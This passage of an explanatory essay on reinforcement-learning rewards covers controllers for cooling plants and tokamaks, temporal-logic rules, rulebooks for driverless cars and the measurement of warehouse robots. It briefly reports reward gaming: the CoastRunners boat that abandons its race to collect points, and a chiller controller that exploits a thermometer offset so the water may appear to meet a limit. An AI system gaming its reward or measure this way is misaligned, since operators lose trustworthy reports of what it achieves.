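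The controller did better on the evaluator's measure, time inside the circle, after training with a reward that also included something else. Only one controller was trained per reward, so some of the difference may be chance, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a reward should copy the evaluator's measure exactly.

### Cooling commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments on two chiller plants, which produce the cold water that cools the air in large buildings. One served a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the AI system read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

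By itself, this reward is highest when everything is off, so only the constraints make the plant cool the building. Luo and colleagues, who worked with the equipment company Trane and the building managers, used 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later measurements, such as a maximum water temperature.

At each decision, the system generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the measurements that had to stay within limits. The system discarded any combination that seemed likely to break a limit, using a wider safety margin where the networks' predictions differed. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, but 5 percent of the time it tried a promising combination with less certain predictions. If no combination was left, or the system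 broke a limit by too much, Trane's old controller took over, and a person had to switch the learned system back on.

The 15-minute horizon made the problem much easier, but it didn't suit slower decisions. A chiller could not turn on or off more than once every two hours, so the researchers used hand-written rules to choose how many to run. Choosing the order in which the chillers took turns required looking weeks ahead, so they left that decision out of the system's control.

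The trial lasted three months at each site. The learned system and Trane's controller ran the plant on alternate days, so that both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They had tuned Trane's controller before the trial, which made it a stronger baseline than the controller in an average plant.

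The learned system used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the mixed-use building, while meeting its constraints about as often as the old controller. The savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the machines ran near full capacity and left little to optimize. Both trials took place as the weather shifted between warmer and cooler, so the savings might be smaller in a hot summer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reasonably describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

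Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and less than a year of operating records. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many settings in those records hardly varied. The neural networks learned to predict energy use well while ignoring the settings, which made them useless for choosing settings. The team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge to catch this. For example, when demand is low, going from two chillers to one should reduce the predicted energy use. They eventually trained only on data from the learned system's own decisions, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. Operating records are therefore much more useful if the settings were varied while they were collected.

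The constraints were also difficult to write. Building managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, leaving the system with no permitted action. Others were stricter than anyone intended, which the team discovered when Trane's controller took actions that the learned system was not allowed to take.

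### Newer work on cooling and fusion

More recent evidence from cooling is limited, given the amount of research. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Researchers also tend to report how accurately a model predicts without measuring how much energy the prediction saves.

A tokamak is a fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, in a ring. Its controller continually adjusts the magnets to keep the plasma in the right shape and position. Conventional controllers first reconstruct the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a learned one that skipped this step on DIII-D, a mid-size American tokamak. The learned controller reached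 its targets on the first run, without further tuning, and kept control through sudden disturbances.

Two papers from November 2026 address the data and models behind such controllers. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* describes a controller trained offline, meaning from existing records, and deployed with help from DIII-D staff. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* addresses how to keep control when the model of the plasma is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related work on tokamaks including KSTAR, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U, although at least one of the EXL-50U studies was done in a simulator calibrated with experiments.

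### Whether a task needs an end

The balloon, cooling and fusion systems shared a few advantages. Sensors measured something close to the desired result every few minutes or more often. Separate limits or a backup controller reduced the damage from bad decisions. The developers also had a simulator or operating records to learn from. But these are successes that researchers chose to publish, so they can't show how often projects with the same advantages fail.

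These examples suggest that having something useful to measure during a task matters more than whether the task ends. Holding a balloon near a station and cooling a building have no natural end, yet developers could train and compare controllers for both. A plasma discharge on DIII-D ends within seconds, but the controller's performance depends on how closely the plasma followed its target during the discharge.

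Go is an exception. It has no official running score, but AlphaGo Zero could rely on final results because it played millions of games quickly. Physical machines can't repeat a task that many times so quickly, so a running measure is usually far more useful for them than a final result.

Some running measures make poor rewards. The boat-racing game CoastRunners had both a finish line and a running score, and rewarding the score led the boat to abandon the race. A driverless car can measure its speed and position many times a second, but those numbers may look excellent until it crashes. If crashes are rare, a careless driver and a careful one can have almost identical records for a long time.

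Even a good measure may be hard to learn from. *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions* describes a simulated glider that had to gain height in a column of rising air. Rewarded only for its climb rate, the glider never learned to fly stably and soon crashed. When the researchers added a penalty for instability, it flew stably but did not stay near the rising air. It did both only after they added a second penalty, for distance from the center of the column. Climb rate was a sensible way to judge the glider, but the designers had to add the kind of guidance that Knox and colleagues warn about.

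A running measure can therefore replace a final result when it is close to what people want and bad decisions affect it fairly soon. Cooling meets both conditions reasonably well, at least over 15 minutes. Driving meets them for progress and fuel use, but not for safety.

### Costs that no sensor records

A reward that leaves out an outcome gives that outcome a value of zero. Knox and colleagues list many effects of driving on those outside the car, including other road users, nearby residents and the government that maintains the roads. Suppose a driverless taxi stops in a bicycle lane to save its passenger 30 seconds, and ten cyclists lose five seconds each going around it. The company records a faster trip, but people lose 20 seconds overall and the cyclists have to ride into traffic.

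The cooling reward also had gaps. It counted electricity but not the water that evaporates in the cooling towers. One of the learned system's strategies was to run the towers harder so that the chillers could work less. If that used more water, the reward would not have reflected it. The reward also treated a kilowatt-hour the same at every time of day, even where the price or the pollution from generating it varies.

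A faulty sensor can hide a problem even when the designers included it in the reward. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. This was a clever correction if the main thermometer was accurate, but if that thermometer was reading too low, the water would have been too warm while appearing to meet the limit.

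Where designers can't list every side effect, they could penalize the system for any change to its surroundings. Knox and colleagues discuss this idea, called impact regularization, and caution that it has some of the same problems as reward shaping. It is hard to make a general penalty apply to harmful changes but not to the ones the machine is there to make, such as moving passengers across a city.

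A more modest approach is to measure some things the reward omits. During a trial like the one at the chiller plants, the operator could record water use, tenant complaints and the number of times each machine starts. Alternating the controllers daily would show differences in these measures fairly quickly.

Alternating the learned system and the old controller from day to day would not reveal differences in wear, because both use the same equipment. If the learned system strained a pump on Monday, the old controller would have to use the damaged pump on Tuesday, and both would look worse from then on. To compare wear, the operator would have to run them on separate plants or keep each in charge long enough to compare maintenance records.

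## Rules that must hold throughout, and what a reward cannot express

A reward assigns a number to each step, but some requirements concern everything a machine does over its working life. The operator of a warehouse robot may want it never to hit a person, to deliver every parcel it picks up, and to keep returning to its charger. Engineers can write these requirements as rules about the robot's whole history and check the history against them.

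### Safety, liveness and recurrence

Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, built from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is at the charger". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain a common version, linear temporal logic, in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. In this notation, G means "always, from now on", F means "now or at some later time", and ¬ means "not".

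| Rule for the robot | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never hit a person | G ¬hit | Safety |
| Deliver the parcel now in the gripper | F delivered | Liveness |
| Keep going back to the charger | GF charger | Recurrence |
| Deliver every parcel after picking it up | G (picked up → F delivered) | Response |
| Eventually move to the new hall for good | FG new hall | Persistence |

A safety rule requires that something bad never happens, as in a strict maintenance goal. A liveness rule requires that something good eventually happens, as in an achievement goal without a deadline. Recurrence is a stronger form of liveness that requires the good thing to happen again and again without end.

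The notation is exact, but people can still write the wrong rule in it. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot must stay off an epoxy floor, which they write as ¬G epoxy. As printed, the formula only forbids the robot from being on the epoxy all the time, so a robot that stepped off once would satisfy it. The rule they describe should be written as G ¬epoxy.

### What a finite record can settle

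These rules apply for all time, but every test ends. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes monitors, programs that read a record as it grows and return "true", "false" or "unknown". A monitor returns "true" only if every possible continuation of the record would satisfy the rule, and "false" only if every continuation would break it, so neither verdict can change later.

| Rule | Can a record confirm it? | Can a record refute it? |
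|---|---|---|
| Never hit a person | No | Yes, with one collision |
| Deliver this parcel | Yes, with the delivery | No |
| Keep going back to the charger | No | No |
| Eventually move to the new hall for good | No | No |
| Go back to the charger at least every eight hours | No | Yes, with one longer gap |
| Deliver this parcel within ten minutes | Yes | Yes |

A monitor's verdict on a recurrence rule, such as "the robot must keep returning to its charger", is always "unknown". A robot that visited its charger 500 times last month might never go back, and one that stayed away all month might start visiting tomorrow. Researchers call a record "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a definite verdict, so every record is ugly under a recurrence rule.

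Adding a deadline makes the recurrence rule testable. Tumova and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators, so that an engineer can require a visit to the charger within every eight-hour period. This makes the rule a safety rule, which a single nine-hour gap between visits violates. Someone has to choose the time limit, but the battery's capacity probably determines it. For most real operations, the version with the deadline is also closer to what the operator wanted.

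Combined with knowledge of the machine, a clean record can sometimes confirm a safety rule that it could not confirm alone. If engineers can show that the robot cannot move without its battery, and a technician has permanently removed the battery, a clean record up to that point confirms the rule. Bollig's examples also include faults that no observer can detect and faults that show up only after an arbitrarily long delay. A hairline crack in the gripper, for example, might leave no trace in the record for months.

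Signal temporal logic also measures how narrowly a robot kept or broke a rule. For an "always" rule, the score is the smallest margin at any moment. If a robot must stay at least 2 meters from people, a closest approach of 2.3 meters scores 0.3 and one of 1.8 meters scores −0.2. This is useful because a robot that often passes at 2.01 meters has broken no rule but deserves attention. However, the score depends on a single moment, so a robot that came too close once can get the same score as one that did so a hundred times.

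### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

Designers can't always replace the logic with a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. One way the paper defines a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if it makes all of those policies equally good and every other policy worse. No such reward exists for one of the paper's examples, in which a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one.

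A smaller example, adapted from another of theirs, needs only a little algebra. A robot alternates between shelves A and B, and takes a box from the left or right end of each. To keep the shelving balanced, it should use opposite ends, but either way round will do. Call the four rewards A-left, A-right, B-left and B-right. Both acceptable policies must earn the highest possible total, V:

A-left + B-right = V

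A-right + B-left = V

The four rewards therefore add up to 2V. The two unacceptable policies, left-left and right-right, use the same four rewards between them, so their totals also add up to 2V. Neither can earn more than V, so both earn exactly V. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

The difficulty disappears if the robot's state includes the end it used last, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 point for switching ends. But the designer has to know what information about the past the state must include.

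Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks without one tended to rise as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their efficient algorithm finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, provided the designer knows the whole environment. Even then, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two warehouses but no single reward that works in both.

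The shelf example is a bigger problem for evaluation than for training. An operator who needs only one good policy can reward left at A and right at B. But an evaluator who uses the same reward to compare robots will give the lowest score to a robot that does the opposite, even though it is just as good.

Training also fails on some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A warehouse robot might have to calibrate its gripper exactly once after installation. One calibration doesn't change a long-run average, so if the reward depends only on the current step, a robot that never calibrates scores the same as one that calibrates once and then behaves identically. Discounting doesn't solve this in general, because no translation from temporal logic to discounted rewards always preserves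 the best policy.

### When a reward is enough

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and gambles between histories. They show that a reward for the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

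| Condition | In plain words | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are comparable, even if the answer is a tie | Refusing to rank harm to an animal against damage to property |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go in a circle | Fast over careful, careful over cheap, cheap over fast |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one doesn't change which is better | A cap on average damage |
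| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst prospects is exactly as good as the middle one | A rule that no amount of work can outweigh |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them by a set factor, but can't reverse it | Using opposite ends of two shelves |

The cap on damage can violate independence. Suppose an operator wants as many sorted parcels as possible, with at most one damaged parcel per shift on average. Plan 1 sorts 900 parcels per shift and damages one. Plan 2 sorts 1,000 and damages two, which is over the cap, so the operator prefers Plan 1. Now suppose the robot follows the chosen plan on only half of its shifts and works slowly on the others, sorting 500 and damaging none. With Plan 1, it averages 700 sorted and 0.5 damaged. With Plan 2, it averages 750 sorted and one damaged, which is within the cap,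 so the operator now prefers Plan 2, even though independence requires the preference between the plans to stay the same.

Continuity fails when a rule has absolute priority. If the penalty for injuring someone is finite, 100 extra parcels will justify some tiny chance of injury. An operator who rejects every such trade has a goal that, in general, no single reward can express. But anyone who switches the robot on accepts some chance of injury, so the operator's real preferences may be closer to a reward with a very high penalty than the stated rule implies.

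Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. If a goal breaks one of the conditions, the designer can change the goal, give the system more memory, or keep the rule separate from the reward. More memory can fix a failure of temporal indifference, as in the shelf example, but it won't help with a cap or an absolute priority.

### Turning a rule into a reward

An automaton, a small machine with a few states, can supply the missing memory by tracking how far the robot has got with a rule. The calibration rule needs three states: "not yet", "once" and "more than once". The automaton gives 1 point for every step spent in "once" and 0 otherwise, so the robot's long-run average reaches 1 only if it calibrates exactly once. The learning system receives the automaton's state along with its own observations, so it can learn to calibrate in "not yet" but not in "once".

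For a recurrence rule, the designer can reward each completed round. Suppose the robot must keep visiting both the packing station and the charger. The automaton registers a visit to the packing station, then one to the charger, and then starts again. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* gives 1 point for each of the automaton's "accepting" transitions (here, each completed round). A robot with a positive average reward keeps completing rounds, so it satisfies the rule.

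Some automata can get stuck. If the rule is to settle eventually in either the north or the south hall, the automaton must commit to one, and after a wrong choice it may never give another reward. The method lets the learner return the automaton to its first state for a penalty, without moving the robot. The penalty must be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. If every policy that keeps resetting does so in at least 2 percent of steps, a penalty of 50 is enough, because the average reward per step is then at most −0.02 × 50 + 0.98 = −0.02. Designers rarely know that percentage, so they have to find a large enough penalty by experiment.

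The researchers compared their method with two earlier ones that used discounting. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each task, training for 10 million steps without resetting the simulated system to its starting state. On many tasks, the earlier methods failed with every combination, while the new one succeeded with at least some combinations on every task. When the earlier methods were allowed resets, neither approach was consistently faster. The largest task had 2,592 states, or 15,426 when combined with the automaton's. The learner kept a separate estimate for each action in each state, which would be impossible for a robot with a camera.

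The guarantee also covers only rules that a system can still satisfy after a bad start. Recurrence qualifies, but "never hit a person" does not, because one collision breaks it permanently. "Eventually stop hitting people" qualifies, even though a robot could satisfy it after many collisions.

An automaton for the safety rule could give a reward of 1 per step until the first collision and 0 afterward. A policy's long-run average reward would then equal the probability that the robot never hits anyone. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that automata can translate rules of this kind into average reward too. But the probability of never hitting anyone is zero for every policy with a fixed hourly risk of collision, as with machines that eventually break. The operator would therefore need to measure the chance of a collision within a stated period, such as a year.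 The same paper notes that no fixed amount of training can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for temporal-logic goals in general, so its own guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training.

### Satisfying a rule and then doing as much work as possible

Operators usually want the robot to follow the rule and also process many parcels. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* combines these goals in a lexicographic objective. Among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule, the aim is to find the one with the highest average reward from the work.

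Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step at the packing station and nothing elsewhere, but must keep going back to the charger. If it works for k steps between visits and loses two steps on each trip, it averages k / (k + 2) points per step. That is 0.90 for k = 18 and 0.99 for k = 198. A longer gap is always better, so no fixed gap is best. A robot that kept lengthening the gap would approach an average of 1 and still visit the charger infinitely often. In practice, its battery would run out long before then, so here again the operator should have set a deadline for each return to the charger.

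To find a good policy with limited memory, the method interrupts the work at random. After an interruption, the learner earns less reward per step until it makes progress on the rule. Rarer interruptions leave more time for work, and the researchers prove that the policy's average reward can come as close to the best possible as the designer likes. In seven small simulations, the learned policies always satisfied the rule and earned close to the highest possible average.

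### Choosing which rule to break

A car sometimes has to break one rule to keep another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, handled such conflicts. Each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, the measure could be the time spent above it, so that a car that has to speed does so briefly. The designers then rank the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

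In the simplest case, a car can't stop before it reaches an obstacle, but it can avoid the obstacle by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses it.

In a harder case, tested in simulated traffic, a car could not avoid a collision. It was traveling at 9.5 meters per second when two oncoming vehicles appeared about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane. Braking at its limit of 3.5 meters per second squared, it needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 meters, to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking reduced the company's liability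 but led to a faster crash. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should settle such priorities after a public debate, and this case is a good reason to do so.

Rankings can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. Designers can leave some pairs of rules unranked or give them equal rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a weighted sum corresponds to giving every rule equal rank, and that a strict order is another special case.

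With strict ranking, but not with weights, the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the top rule is to minimize the probability of a collision and progress comes last, the car's best option is probably to stay parked. Thresholds reduce this problem. In Censi and colleagues' clearance rule, the violation is zero beyond a set distance from an obstacle, so the choice then depends on the lower rules. The designer still has to choose that distance, much as someone writing a reward has to choose a weight.

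nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### Rules that depend on uncertain perception

All of these methods require knowing whether statements such as "a pedestrian is present" are true, but a camera system provides only a probability. Suppose a robot's person detector gives a false alarm in one image out of 10,000. At ten images a second, that is 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the rule is that the robot must never move while a person is within 2 meters, a monitor that relies on the detector will soon report a violation that never happened. That verdict is permanent, even if the robot follows the rule for the next 1,000 hours.

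Rewards depend on detectors too, since a crash can be penalized only if it is detected. But a few false alarms change the average reward only slightly, while a single one can reverse the result of checking a safety rule or leave an automaton in the wrong state for a long time. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) finds that most work combining automata or temporal logic with deep learning ignores detection errors, and cites experiments in which existing algorithms handled them badly.

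Planners can work with probabilities instead. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) presents a robot that has only a rough idea of where its destinations are and keeps revising its plan. The method is for tasks that the robot can finish, such as going to one place and then another, so it doesn't cover rules that must hold forever. Tumova and colleagues describe versions of temporal logic that limit the probability of breaking a rule. An engineer could then require the robot to stop whenever the chance that a person is within 2 meters exceeds one in 1,000. This works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate where the robot operates, and a detector that is reliable in a bright warehouse may not be in a dark loading bay.

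The objection is therefore serious for a robot that must act on a rule immediately. It is weaker for an evaluator, who can add cameras, measure distances with better instruments and have people review every apparent violation before counting it.

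## Measuring robots over hours and days of work

A parcel robot makes an attempt every few seconds. At three seconds per parcel, it makes 9,600 attempts in an eight-hour shift, so a robot that succeeds in 99 percent of its attempts still fails 96 times. Small differences in the success rate therefore make large differences in the number of failures per shift.

| Success per attempt | Average time between failures | Failures per shift |
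|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 minute | 480 |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 96 |
| 99.9% | 50 minutes | about 10 |
| 99.99% | 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 |

Based on interviews with roboticists, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the reliability of commercial warehouse picking robots at over 99 percent and possibly 99.9 percent. At three seconds per parcel, 99 percent reliability means a failure every five minutes on average, while 99.9 percent means one every 50 minutes.

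A short test can't reliably distinguish a robot with a 95 percent success rate from one with a 99 percent success rate. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which presents a simulator for factory work, calculates that a robot with a 95 percent success rate completes 20 jobs in a row only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent, it does so 82 percent of the time. A robot that passes all 20 trials could therefore still fail every few minutes on the job.

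The success rate also counts all failures equally. If the robot misses a parcel and tries again, it loses a couple of seconds, but if it jams a parcel under the belt, the line may stop until someone clears it.

### Errors that carry over

The 20-job calculation assumes that each job is independent of the one before. In practice, a parcel that lands crooked may still be in the way when the robot reaches for the next one. Suppose a robot fails 1 percent of the time after a success but 50 percent of the time after a failure. Its long-run failure rate, f, satisfies

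f = 0.5f + 0.01(1 − f)

which gives about 2 percent. If the robot fails 90 percent of the time after a failure, the long-run rate is about 9 percent. A tester who cleared the belt before every attempt would measure 1 percent in both cases.

Such failures also come in clusters. At three seconds per attempt, the robot with the 9 percent rate would make 1,200 attempts an hour and fail about 109 times, but those failures would fall into only about 11 separate incidents. The failure rate measured over that hour would therefore be roughly as uncertain as a count of 11.

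Tommoro Robotics ran into this problem while developing a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *Habilis-β* (2026), early models often succeeded in single trials but deteriorated quickly when they had to repeat the task. The developers suspected this was because each training example started from a tidy scene and stopped at the first success. So they recorded people operating the robot through many cycles in a row, with each cycle starting where the previous one ended. This resembles reset-free training, except that the robot learns from human demonstrations.

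### Throughput, interventions, availability and recovery

Four measures describe a long run better than a success rate. Throughput is the number of jobs completed per hour. Mean time between interventions is the operating time divided by the number of times the system needed outside help. Availability is the share of scheduled time in which the system can work. Recovery time is the time from when a fault is detected until the system is working by itself again.

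Suppose a robot stops 12 times in an eight-hour shift, and a worker takes five minutes to get it going each time. It loses one hour and works for seven, so its mean time between interventions is 35 minutes. If these stops are the only downtime, its availability is

35 / (35 + 5) = 87.5 percent

A robot that sorts 1,000 parcels an hour while running would average 875 per scheduled hour at 87.5 percent availability. Either halving the recovery time or doubling the time between interventions would raise availability to 93 percent, but the worker would still be called 12 times per shift after the first change, compared with six after the second.

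Each measure can improve without the robot getting any better.

| Measure | An easy way to improve it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Count dropped or misplaced parcels as sorted | Errors per 1,000 parcels |
| Time between interventions | Work slowly, or give some kinds of help another name | Interventions per 1,000 parcels and total minutes of help |
| Availability | Leave charging and repairs out of the scheduled hours | Downtime by cause, over the whole day |
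| Recovery time | Restart quickly without fixing the fault | Share of faults that soon return |

Working slowly is probably the simplest way to inflate the time between interventions. If two robots each need help with 1 percent of parcels, one that takes three seconds per parcel runs for an average of five minutes between interventions, while one that takes 30 seconds runs for 50.

The definition of an intervention matters as much as the count. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a humanoid robot that loaded three sheet-metal parts at a time for welding. Figure's targets were 84 seconds per cycle, correct loading in more than 99 percent of cycles, and no interventions, defined as a human having to pause or reset the robot. An eight-hour shift has about 343 such cycles, so the robot could load parts wrongly in three of them and still meet every target,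 as long as workers corrected the parts without pausing or resetting it. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* reports only a few hardware failures in more than 1,250 operating hours but doesn't give the number of interventions.

*Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the minutes of human help as well as the number of interventions, with separate totals for correcting, rescuing, resetting and teaching the robot. This makes it harder to hide help by relabeling it, because it still counts toward one of the totals. For parcel handling, Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* uses another sensible measure, "effective throughput", which is the robot's speed relative to the human demonstrations it learned from, including any time spent on resets. A score of 1.1 means the robot was 10 percent faster than the demonstrations,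 so a high score is easier to reach if the demonstrators worked slowly.

### One-hour runs with a humanoid robot

Tommoro tested its model, Habilis-β, on a two-armed humanoid robot. For an hour, the robot repeatedly took one item from each of two bins, waited for a box to pass on a conveyor, and dropped both items into it. An operator recorded an intervention and reset the scene whenever the robot took too long or the operator had to stop it. Workers shuffled the bins after five consecutive interventions, and refilled them if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row.

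The comparison models were Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Tommoro trained each once on standard data and once on its own mixture of repeated cycles and "play", in which a person moves the robot around without a set task.

| Model | Training data | Tasks per hour | Seconds between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46.1 | 19.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 53.7 | 33.0% |
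| GR00T N1.5 | Cycles and play | 63 | 78.2 | 57.7% |
| π0.5 | Cycles and play | 79 | 94.6 | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | Cycles and play, sped up | 124 | 137.4 | 82.7% |

In Tommoro's headline comparison, Habilis-β completes 124 tasks an hour and π0.5 trained on standard data completes 19. Training π0.5 on the new data closes more than half of that gap. This supports the idea that robots need practice in continuing from where the last cycle ended, although the play data may account for some of the gain.

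The remaining lead is harder to judge. Habilis-β needed about 26 interventions in its hour, and π0.5 with the new data needed about 38. If both models had the same true rate and interventions occurred independently, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The lead in completed tasks is more convincing. Even so, a robot that needs help about every two minutes would keep a worker beside it for most of the shift.

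In simulation, the developers also compared Habilis-β with a slower version of itself. Speeding up the movements that didn't require precision raised throughput from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour and the success rate from 76.8 to 78.5 percent. But the mean time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds, because the robot made many more attempts an hour, even though each was slightly less likely to fail. The slower version would therefore look better if judged only by the time between interventions.

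The simulated test also shows how much a time limit can contribute to a score. Two of the three tasks had a 15-second limit and the third had a 30-second limit, for an average of 20 seconds. GR00T with standard data succeeded in only 0.5 percent of its attempts but still averaged 20.4 seconds between interventions. A robot that never moved would have averaged 20 seconds, or ten minutes if each task had a ten-minute limit.

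### Jobs still unfinished when the test stops

A test that measures how long jobs take usually ends with some of them incomplete. Suppose a tester times four jobs. Three finish after 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and the test ends when the fourth has been running for 15 seconds. The tester knows this job takes more than 15 seconds, but not how much more. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

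To estimate the share of jobs that finish within 20 seconds, the tester could leave out the unfinished job, which gives two out of three, or 67 percent. This tends to make the robot look too fast, because long jobs are the most likely to be cut off. Counting the unfinished job as a failure gives two out of four, or 50 percent, which is too low if the job would have finished at 18 seconds.

The Kaplan–Meier method includes each job until it finishes or observation of it ends. One of the four jobs finishes at 10 seconds, so three quarters are still running. One of those is then cut off before it finishes, leaving two under observation. One of these two finishes at 20 seconds, which halves the unfinished share to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The method therefore estimates that 62.5 percent of jobs finish within 20 seconds.

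The method assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to how the job was going. If an operator ends a run because the robot looks stuck, the estimate will be too favorable.

Some jobs can never finish, for instance because the robot has thrown the item on the floor. Waiting longer would make no difference, so these jobs aren't censored, and the next test gives them an infinite completion time.

### Time-to-success curves in PhAIL

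PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) is a public test of robot-control models from the company Positronic Robotics. When the test launched in March 2026, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that it would use units per hour and mean time between failures instead of the success rate used in academic research. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes the method and results. A single robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another, with a time limit of 30 seconds per item. Software randomly picks which model runs next. The operator doesn't know which model is running and can only trigger a safety stop.

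Blinding and shuffling matter because small changes in the setup can have large effects. Moving the camera and bin from opposite sides to the same side changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points, far more than the gap between the best two models. If someone moved the camera between one model's tests and the other's, the comparison could be worthless.

For each model, Arkhangelskiy plots the share of items successfully moved against the time taken. An early rise in the curve means the robot is fast, and a plateau at 90 percent means it fails permanently on one item in ten, for example by dropping or losing it. Arkhangelskiy treats time-outs as censored because the robot was still working when time ran out. This may overstate the performance of a robot that keeps repeating a movement that can't succeed.

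The test compared four models trained on the same 13 hours of demonstrations. SmolVLA was clearly the worst. The table shows the other three, with a person operating the same robot by remote control as the reference. When calculating the average time, Arkhangelskiy counts anything over 240 seconds, including a permanent failure, as 240 seconds.

| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | ACT | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
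| Average seconds per item | 77.7 | 77.2 | 100.9 | 10.5 |
| Speed relative to the operator, averaged over objects | 13.8% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 100% |
| Items moved within 30 seconds | 47% | 51% | 44% | n/a |
| Chance of beating the operator's time | 10.0% | 9.5% | 13.4% | n/a |

Each of the three models ranks first on at least one row. ACT succeeds very quickly more often than the other two, so it is the most likely to beat the operator on a single item, but it is slower on average. A warehouse that pays for total output should prefer π0.5 or GR00T. Arkhangelskiy found no reliable difference between those two on any test.

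The leaderboard's website still advertised four models in August 2026, according to reading notes also titled *PhAIL* (2026).

Comparing whole curves also detected differences with fewer runs. Arkhangelskiy measured the largest vertical gap between two models' curves for each object and averaged the gaps. With 25 runs per object, this method detected the difference between GR00T and ACT in 80 percent of simulated repetitions. Counting successes within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach that rate even with 30 runs. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points in a pass-or-fail score takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs. Yet the 13 robotics papers that Arkhangelskiy surveyed typically used 10 to 20 runs, with no confidence intervals. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also separated competing robot policies sooner by measuring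 progress through a task instead of success alone.

The curve test can show that two models differ without showing which is better, because that depends on whether the operator values speed, reliability or total output.

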